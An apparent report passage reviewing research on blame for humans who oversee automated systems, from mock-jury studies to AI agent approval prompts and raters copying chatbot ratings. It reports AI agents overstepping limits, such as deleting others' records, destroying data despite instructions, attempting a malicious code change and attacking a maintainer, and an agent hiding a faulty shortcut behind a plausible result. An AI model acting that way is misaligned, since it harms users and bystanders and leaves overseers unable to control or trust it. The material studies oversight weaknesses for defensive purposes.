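Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In two studies, 198 and 317 participants read several stories in which a lone driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always human for some participants and always software for others. On average, participants blamed the software more than the human for the same mistake. They blamed both kinds of driver less in harder situations. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

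Participants blamed the software more even though they expected it to make more mistakes than people, so the extra blame did not come from thinking it was the better driver. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this directly.

The two sets of experiments differ in whether there was a human driver to blame. Awad and Levine put a human and a machine in the same car, so participants could compare the two. In the later stories, the software drove alone. The results are therefore compatible, since people judge software harshly when it drives alone but less harshly when a person is there to catch its mistakes. A company that adds a human supervisor may gain some protection from blame even if the supervisor makes the car no safer.

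*Who's to Blame?* covers a third arrangement, in which a human and a machine act independently and neither supervises the other. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. The extra blame for humans in Awad and Levine's stories may therefore depend on one driver having the job of correcting the other, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

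### Drivers who could not have stopped the crash

To show that people blame a human too much, an experiment needs a standard for how much blame the human deserves. Showing that they blame the human more than the machine is not enough, because the human may deserve more blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) used the driver's ability to prevent the crash as the standard.

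The researchers gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five versions of a story. A partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly asks its driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn does not, and the car crashes. In one version Robyn had been watching the road, and in the other four Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

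Participants recognised that Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over when distracted, but they held Robyn no less responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the car and its manufacturer scored more than 50 points below Robyn on a 100-point scale, and they did not score higher when Robyn was less able to act. Participants also held Robyn about equally responsible whether the distraction was a chosen activity or a wandering mind. Beckers and colleagues call the mismatch between blame and ability a "culpability gap".

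Many participants defended their ratings by arguing that, by using the car, Robyn had agreed to supervise it and should have known that the automation could fail. This argument is good if Robyn was reading the news, because Robyn chose to stop watching. It is weaker if Robyn's mind wandered, since experiments on vigilance show that long, uneventful monitoring causes such lapses involuntarily. The story did not mention that research, and 201 of the 250 participants never or rarely drove a partially automated car. An expert witness might have changed their minds, but the study did not test this.

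*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports a similar result from a hospital story in which an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first of two experiments, 260 people rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise each decision or only monitored the system and could step in, although Baum and Laux think these two roles differ in kind. They held her much less responsible only when the hospital had taken her out of the loop.

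In the second experiment, with 520 people, some versions of the story described a system that did not respond to the considerations its users would find decisive, and nobody who understood the system could answer for its behaviour. These flaws raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board but did not lower the nurse's. A nurse who proves that the hospital gave her a badly designed system might therefore increase the blame on the board without reducing her own.

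### Who chose the harmful act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who gave the orders in a story about hacking bank accounts. When a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack accounts, participants rated the system's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the system's at 47.

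The researchers then reversed the roles. When the AI system told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, the person received about 87 points and the system 57. When the system told the person only to make money and hacking was the person's own idea, the person received 94 and the system 25.

The person in this experiment resembled a relay in carrying out a machine's instruction, but knew that the act was wrong and could have refused. Most people would think that person deserved the blame. The result is weak evidence of how people would judge a clerk who passes on a loan refusal and cannot tell whether it is mistaken.

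Carro and Lagnado also found that how much participants blamed the user depended on who else was in the story. In the version where the user had only asked for money, they added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, while their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In another version, they divided the system into a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, and the user's blame score fell from 50 to 28. A lawyer defending a clerk would therefore have reason to tell the jury about everyone who built, bought and configured the software.

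A company might also benefit from making its machine sound intelligent. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 participants a story about a farming company whose robot used a fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot more if the story said it had concepts of pollution and human health and some model of human minds. They also judged the company less reckless for using it. Kneer and Stuart conclude that blame shifts from the user to the machine. The evidence that the user is blamed less is weaker, because the drop in blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

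### Taking the AI off the verdict form

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation, so if jurors blame it, a court has to assign that blame to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives it in an experiment with 199 mock jurors, all US residents recruited online who had at least a bachelor's degree. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, such care would probably have prevented the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

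Each participant then judged two of four stories, in all of which the victim lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software and posts the recordings online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gives a friend a diet from a chatbot and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the chatbot's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
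- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trains the chatbot on it, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website on a server shared with an electronics shop. The system deletes the shop's records without asking.

In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants did so in about 40% of answers on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet, where nothing showed that the company's product had caused the harm.

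The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% among the other three parties. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript in the first round now gave different ones.

| Answer | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
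| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI system's entire 15% to the company. This is the right answer if a company should be responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for answers that instead move some of the AI system's share to the victim or the user, beyond a small margin for rounding. Of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, 71 (73%) showed blame leakage.

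Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions as before. If the AI system had a share of a per cent and another party had s per cent, that party's new share is:

new share = 100s / (100 − a)

The author's 10% therefore becomes 11.8%. American courts usually use this method when they reallocate the share of a party who cannot pay. By this second standard, participant B did not shift any blame unfairly, and blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers (27%). This count excludes two answers that gave the AI system all the fault. Participant C leaked blame by either standard.

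The 73% measures how often jurors did not make the company fully responsible for its AI, while the 27% measures how often they blamed the victim or the user more than scaling up their first answer would have. Even the 27% may include jurors who simply changed their minds, because no group answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

These shifts could cost victims money. Where courts subtract the victim's share of the fault from the damages, the author would receive $75,000 under participant C's second answer and $90,000 under participant A's. Shifting blame to the user can also hurt the victim, since a user is less likely than a company to be able to pay.

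Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that the company would have to cover the full award if the user could not pay. This would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, or lower the share of fault a jury assigns to the user.

In a third round, the researchers taught some participants a rule under which a small change in fault could decide who paid or whether the victim received anything. Jurors who knew such a rule might be tempted to find a rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. Among participants who learned a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not.

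### How responsible overseers feel

Onlookers may judge overseers differently from how overseers judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but a decision-support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

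Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the group with one action was doing trivial monitoring, and its members rarely rejected the action. Although they felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer more responsible.

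The same group also made the best decisions, because the support system always left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. A deployer may therefore have to choose between a safer drone and an overseer who feels responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could be tempted to add a pseudo-choice, such as a second option that nobody should pick. That might make the overseer feel more responsible without giving them more control over the outcome.

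So someone who only confirms a machine's choices might feel little responsibility and be surprised that other people disagree, as they did about the nurse in the hospital story. But the two experiments used different tasks, and no participant in the drone study judged anyone else.

### The incentive to defer

Researchers at Brown University asked 1,334 American adults (a figure from 2 Minute Medicine) to judge a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI system had detected the abnormality. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said that missing an abnormality the AI had found could leave radiologists worse off legally than missing it without any AI. According to Penn State,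 participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality than if it had detected it.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants were less severe when they learned the AI system's error rates. This makes sense, because a juror who knows only that the software flagged a real abnormality may think the radiologist ignored a reliable alarm. But if only 5 of every 100 flagged scans contain an abnormality (an invented figure), a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right.

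Blame also depended on how many times the radiologist had read the scan. In a follow-up study, the software flagged a CT scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding in the brain. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the software flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading may therefore protect the radiologist, but it takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

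Experiments on treatment decisions show a similar preference for doctors who agree with the machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice and the patient is harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American laypeople and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. In their story, a patient with ovarian cancer is harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

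These are the American ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI system had recommended it | AI system had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the doctor scored 0.42 points higher if the AI system had recommended it. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as good news for medical AI, because fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using it. But the results also give doctors a reason to defer to the AI. Participants rated accepting advice to give standard care as more reasonable than rejecting it, and they rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as about equally reasonable. On average, accepting every recommendation would not have lowered a doctor's rating.

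Radiologists face a similar incentive. Following a false alarm usually means another test for the patient, while dismissing a true one can lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who finds nothing has some protection if the software also finds nothing. One who works defensively might therefore follow every flag and look less carefully at the remaining scans. The hospital would still be paying for an independent opinion but would often get only the software's. But the differences in the treatment experiments were small, and all these studies measured what jurors or experts might think, not whether doctors change their behaviour in response.

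### Whether people over-blame the nearest human

In these experiments, people blamed software that swerved into a pedestrian or chose to hack bank accounts, and they blamed a nurse much less when she was out of the loop, so they do not automatically blame the human closest to the harm. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether participants assigned more fault to parties with the duty and ability to prevent the harm. They compared pairs of parties that a participant thought had caused the harm unintentionally, where one party had more of these two features than the other. That party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of 381 pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random.

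People seem most likely to blame someone too much when that person was formally allowed to intervene but had little practical ability to do so. Many people who relay a machine's decisions are in this position. Participants apparently treated a steering wheel or the power to step in as real control, and made little allowance for how supervising a machine affects attention. The evidence comes mainly from the stories about Robyn and the nurse, and it shows excessive blame only if people deserve less blame when they are less able to prevent a harm.

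None of these experiments described a clerk whose employer allows only seconds for each file. A researcher could test the moral crumple zone more directly by varying that time and checking whether blame moves from the clerk to the employer.

### From a short story to a trial

A written scenario gives participants a few agreed facts, while jurors hear lawyers dispute the facts, often for days. A defence lawyer can call an expert on vigilance or produce the employer's staffing records. Such evidence could reduce the blame on the operator, just as information about error rates reduced it for radiologists. But a trial also brings in grieving relatives and press coverage, which could increase the blame.

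Jurors also decide as a group. Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences between individuals may grow when people adopt the majority view around them. The radiologist figures illustrate how. If each of 12 jurors independently had a 75% chance of finding the radiologist at fault, at least seven would start out with that view in about 95% of juries, compared with 47% of juries if the chance were 53%. The calculation covers only first impressions, and deliberation could reinforce or correct a mistaken majority.

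Real juries may behave differently from the mock jurors in these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's finding that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, which could offset some of the leniency towards manufacturers that Awad and Levine predict. They also cite a study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where doing so denies the victim all compensation. The mock jurors rarely adjusted their answers in this way, so they may have been less concerned about the consequences than real jurors are, although other differences between the states could also explain the study's result.

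The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size. The incentive to defer may also extend beyond lay juries. In Germany, court-appointed experts strongly influence malpractice cases, and the German doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' study rated accepting advice to provide standard care at 6.03 points and rejecting it at 5.31.

Many disputes never reach a jury, so whom people other than jurors blame can matter more. In Tempe, for example, no jury divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez.

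## People who approve AI agents' actions or label AI training data

An AI agent uses a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents need a person's approval before they act. This overseer is often also the user who set the task and wants it finished.

### One click per action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a website. The model breaks the goal into steps and picks a first action, such as a command that deletes some old files. The software shows her the command, often with a short description, and waits for her approval. If she approves, the command runs, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. If she refuses, the agent usually looks for another way. She can also turn off approval requests for commands of that kind.

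A programmer who approves every prompt from an AI agent without reading it is only a relay, yet a programmer who answers dozens of prompts in a session ranks highest on Chiodo and colleagues' scale, as a decider throughout. Each prompt is a real query in their sense, because a refusal sends the work in a different direction. Companies describe the role in similar terms. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

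### How often people say yes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97% in August 2026.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly every command if nearly all commands are safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do disagree when asked about the work as a whole.

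To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

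Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The human testers refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a live database. The decline over a session may be partly due to selection, since the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own product. Still, real users could do several times better than 13.6% and miss most of the danger.

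Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### From approving to interrupting

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned approval prompts off or told the software not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

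Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent run without any manual approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. For other machines, this change is described as moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

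The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The reasons for interrupting also matter. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is close to oversight. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

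People are less involved in AI agents' most complex actions, which are the hardest to check. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the simplest actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, but in only 67% of the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A session returns to manual prompts if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. The user then has to take over from an agent that has repeatedly tried something risky, perhaps after not watching it for an hour. Bainbridge described this handover problem in industrial plants. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

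Some engineers already divide their attention this way. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in only when necessary, but personally reviews work that touches other teams. Employers are also requiring less review. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that in a survey by the software company JumpCloud, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months.

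### Volume, speed and the agent's own account

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities the overseer needs. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, reach similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

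One mechanism is the volume of text a reviewer would have to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, which produced a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log at an ordinary pace would take about half an hour, far longer than looking up the answer.

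An agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. A person watching it run must work out what matters while the plan keeps changing, without the fixed text that a log provides afterwards. A wrong assumption in the second step may affect 20 later steps before anyone notices it.

People who cannot read everything rely on the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But the agent under review wrote that plan, so the plan may contain the same mistake as the agent's work. The programmer is in the same position as the loan clerk who can judge the software only by the score it produces.

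Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before passing an action to its automated check, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the check performed worse when it also received those explanations and the output of the agent's tools. Human approvers, by contrast, normally read the explanations.

A correct summary can also hide a faulty method. In the biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. Anyone who had approved the output would also have approved a method that could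 fail on the next batch of flies.

Passi and Singh's conditions for overseeing an agent are much the same as those for checking any machine: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They observed that developers mostly provide the means to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. One laboratory is a narrow basis for a claim about the industry, but the testers' results are what one would expect if the claim were true.

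People can still stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that a human reviewer did so in July 2026 by refusing a harmful code change. The reviewer could read the whole change, had time to consider it, and had clear authority to refuse it. An outsider had also tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). A person who only relays a machine's decision may have the authority to refuse, but usually lacks the time, the full evidence and a second opinion.

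### Contributors who do not understand their own code

Volunteers who review code for public software projects also deal with contributors who act as relays. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) describes contributors who paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot and post whatever comes back. The reviewer thinks a colleague is answering, but the contributor is only passing on the chatbot's replies under their own name, much like the women who spoke a chatbot's replies in the echoborg experiments.

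*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined code submissions that reviewers had flagged as low-quality AI output, and found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of cases. The volunteers behind matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs, now require a person who can show that they understand the change, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Someone who only relays an AI's output can satisfy a rule that merely requires a human, but will struggle to show that they understand the change.

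### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Human judgement also enters AI systems during training. Developers pay people to write good answers, or to compare two answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices. Training then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer can then claim that people shaped the model's behaviour, provided people made the choices themselves.

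Someone paid by the task can earn more by pasting it into a chatbot and submitting the reply. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how often workers did this. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a detector on summaries they knew to be by people or by ChatGPT. The detector classified 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) as machine-written, depending on how strict they made it. It classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

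Later measurements vary widely. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected language model use by 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk.

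Xu and Malkin inferred chatbot use from copy-and-paste patterns and participants' admissions, so they could not confirm any individual case. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were not working independently. The low figure on Prolific may still worry researchers more, because nobody there admitted to using a chatbot.

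Buyers of such work may not notice when a chatbot produced it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen chatbot-produced answers. Only five of those 44 had used detection software.

These studies cover summaries and survey answers. None observed people whose job is to rate a chatbot's replies for a developer. Those raters may be supervised more closely, but their work may also be easier to fake, because a choice between two answers has no writing style to detect. The share of copied ratings behind today's models is therefore unknown.

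### What copied ratings do to a model

Suppose that a share h of people prefer answer A to answer B, that a chatbot picks A with probability m, and that raters copy a share q of their choices from it. The developer's data then show:

recorded preference for A = (1 − q)h + qm

Suppose A is a long, confident answer and B is a short one that admits some doubt. If 40% of people prefer A, the chatbot picks A 90% of the time, and raters copy the chatbot's choice a third of the time, the data show a 57% preference for A. Although most people prefer B, the reward model learns to score A higher, and training pushes the main model towards long, confident answers. In this example, the data show a majority for A whenever raters copy more than a fifth of the chatbot's choices.

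Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem, because copied choices are all biased in the same direction and so don't cancel out in a large sample the way random errors tend to.

Quality control can make things worse, because developers often check ratings by how well raters agree with one another. In the example, two people who judge for themselves agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), while two who copy from the chatbot agree 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). A developer that drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues would tend to drop the honest ones.

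The invented numbers exaggerate a real difference. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, about 30% of the apparently human answers were in favor of deleting it, compared with 11% of the suspected chatbot answers. The suspected chatbot answers were also more alike. A model trained on a mixture of the two would give too little weight to deletion, which many people had asked for.

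Ratings copied from a chatbot do not necessarily produce a worse model overall. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that the summaries workers produced with chatbots were of high quality but lacked variety. Some developers openly use AI ratings in place of human ones, but they choose the model, write its instructions and can test it. When raters secretly copy a chatbot's ratings, the developer doesn't know which chatbot they used or what they asked it to do.

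Copied ratings more clearly weaken the claim of human oversight. A developer that reports 100,000 human ratings, a third of them copied from a chatbot, has about 67,000 and cannot tell which they are. If the raters consulted an earlier version of the model being trained, the earlier version is partly grading its successor, and a mistake the two share may go uncorrected. Testing the finished model against the same ratings would not reveal the problem, because a high score would partly measure agreement with the chatbot.

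Unlike the bank clerk, a rater who copies a chatbot's answer chooses to relay it. The rater was asked a real question and could have answered it, so they are at fault for presenting the chatbot's judgement as their own. The developer is still responsible for the data it bought, particularly if it paid too little to make honest work worthwhile.

### When approvals become training data

Permission prompts may cause a similar problem. Developers often judge agents partly by how users respond to them, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired user's approval could count as evidence of good work. Training would then favour whatever users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make later users less attentive, so their approvals would be less informative. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this feedback loop could occur, but they have not measured it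 in a working system.

The testers' results suggest that a user's approval may give a developer little evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and, late in a session, 95% of the dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.98%.

### One named owner for each agent

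If people cannot usefully approve every action, a company can make one person responsible for everything an agent does. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, calls his company's version "accountability end to end" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Brandwine says that if his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible for it.

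The proposal gives people harmed by an agent someone to demand an explanation from. The matplotlib volunteer who writes The Shamblog had no one to ask when an agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. At first nobody knew who owned the agent, though the operator later came forward. A named owner also has a reason to be careful before setting an agent to work, as the commander does in Champagne and Tonkens's argument.

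However, recording a person's name in a log does not give that person control over the agent. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that an agent's actions arise from its training data, objectives, design and live inputs, which no single party fully controls, and that it acts too fast for people to intercept. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts the case of an entrepreneur who built software with a coding agent from the company Replit. He wrote his key restrictions in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records. He was clearly the agent's owner, but his instructions did not limit what it was able to do.

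Being answerable for an agent is different from being to blame for it. An owner can reasonably be expected to explain what an agent was for, what access it had and who approved that access. Amazon's log entries help with this because they record the agent's actions separately from the employee's. Blame should depend on what the owner could have done. An engineer who gives an agent access to a live database when a copy would have been enough is at fault. An employee whose manager names her as the owner of 40 agents that another team configured is in the same position as the clerk, despite her better title.

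Passi and Singh recommend that organisations make someone responsible for an agent only if they also give that person the time, training, authority and expertise to oversee it. Hembree adds that Amazon sells services for running agents and would gain if its customers gave up manual checks. Brandwine may still be right, but Amazon's interest is a reason to examine what a customer replaces those checks with. A company has named the wrong owner if that person needs someone else's permission to narrow the agent's access or switch it off.

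## Ways of making the human check real, and how they have fared in tests

A company that wants its reviewers to do more than relay a machine's decisions can change what they see, how long they work and what happens when they disagree with the machine. Researchers have studied some of these remedies in practice, including written reasons in a competition and planted errors at airport checkpoints. Others have been tested only in laboratories or are supported only by argument.

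### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A doctor who sees the software's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has to commit to her own answer before seeing the software's, she must examine the evidence herself, and the software's answer becomes a second opinion. Psychologists call requirements like this "cognitive forcing".

Early results were encouraging. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people made choices about food with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think, for example by having them answer before seeing the advice, than when it showed them the advice with an explanation. However, they gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that were most effective.

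Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested asking people for their own judgment before showing them advice from a failing AI system. They had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

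The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, while those who had seen the advice first were right 65% of the time.

This gap may be partly due to chance. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a 95% interval from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. But the two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037). The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it tested more than the effect of bad advice. The safest conclusion is that judging first did not provide the protection the researchers predicted.

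The physicians who answered first could still classify the sounds. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they abandoned some of the correct ones after seeing the advice. This was more reasonable than it looks. Let d be the doctor's accuracy and a the machine's, and suppose that their errors are independent. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and:

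probability that the doctor is right = d(1 − a) / [d(1 − a) + (1 − d)a]

A doctor who is right 75% of the time (an invented figure) and believes the machine is right 96% of the time should give herself only an 11% chance of being right when they disagree. If she knew that the machine's accuracy had dropped to 60%, she would put her chance at 67% and keep her answer. Judging the case before she sees the machine's answer shows her that they disagree, but she also needs to know how accurate the machine is now.

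Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had deteriorated, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. They lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI.

A hospital could make better use of those first answers than an individual doctor can. The doctor in the example would disagree with the machine on 30% of sounds when it was 90% accurate, and on 75% when it was always wrong. A hospital that recorded every doctor's first answer could notice the rise in disagreement and switch the system off. Judging first may also keep doctors in practice, although it takes longer.

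### Written reasons

A reviewer who sees a machine's reasons for a recommendation should be able to spot a bad recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), using a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Their 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 entries to a health challenge should advance. They worked without AI, with recommendations alone from the language model GPT-4, or with its recommendations and written reasons.

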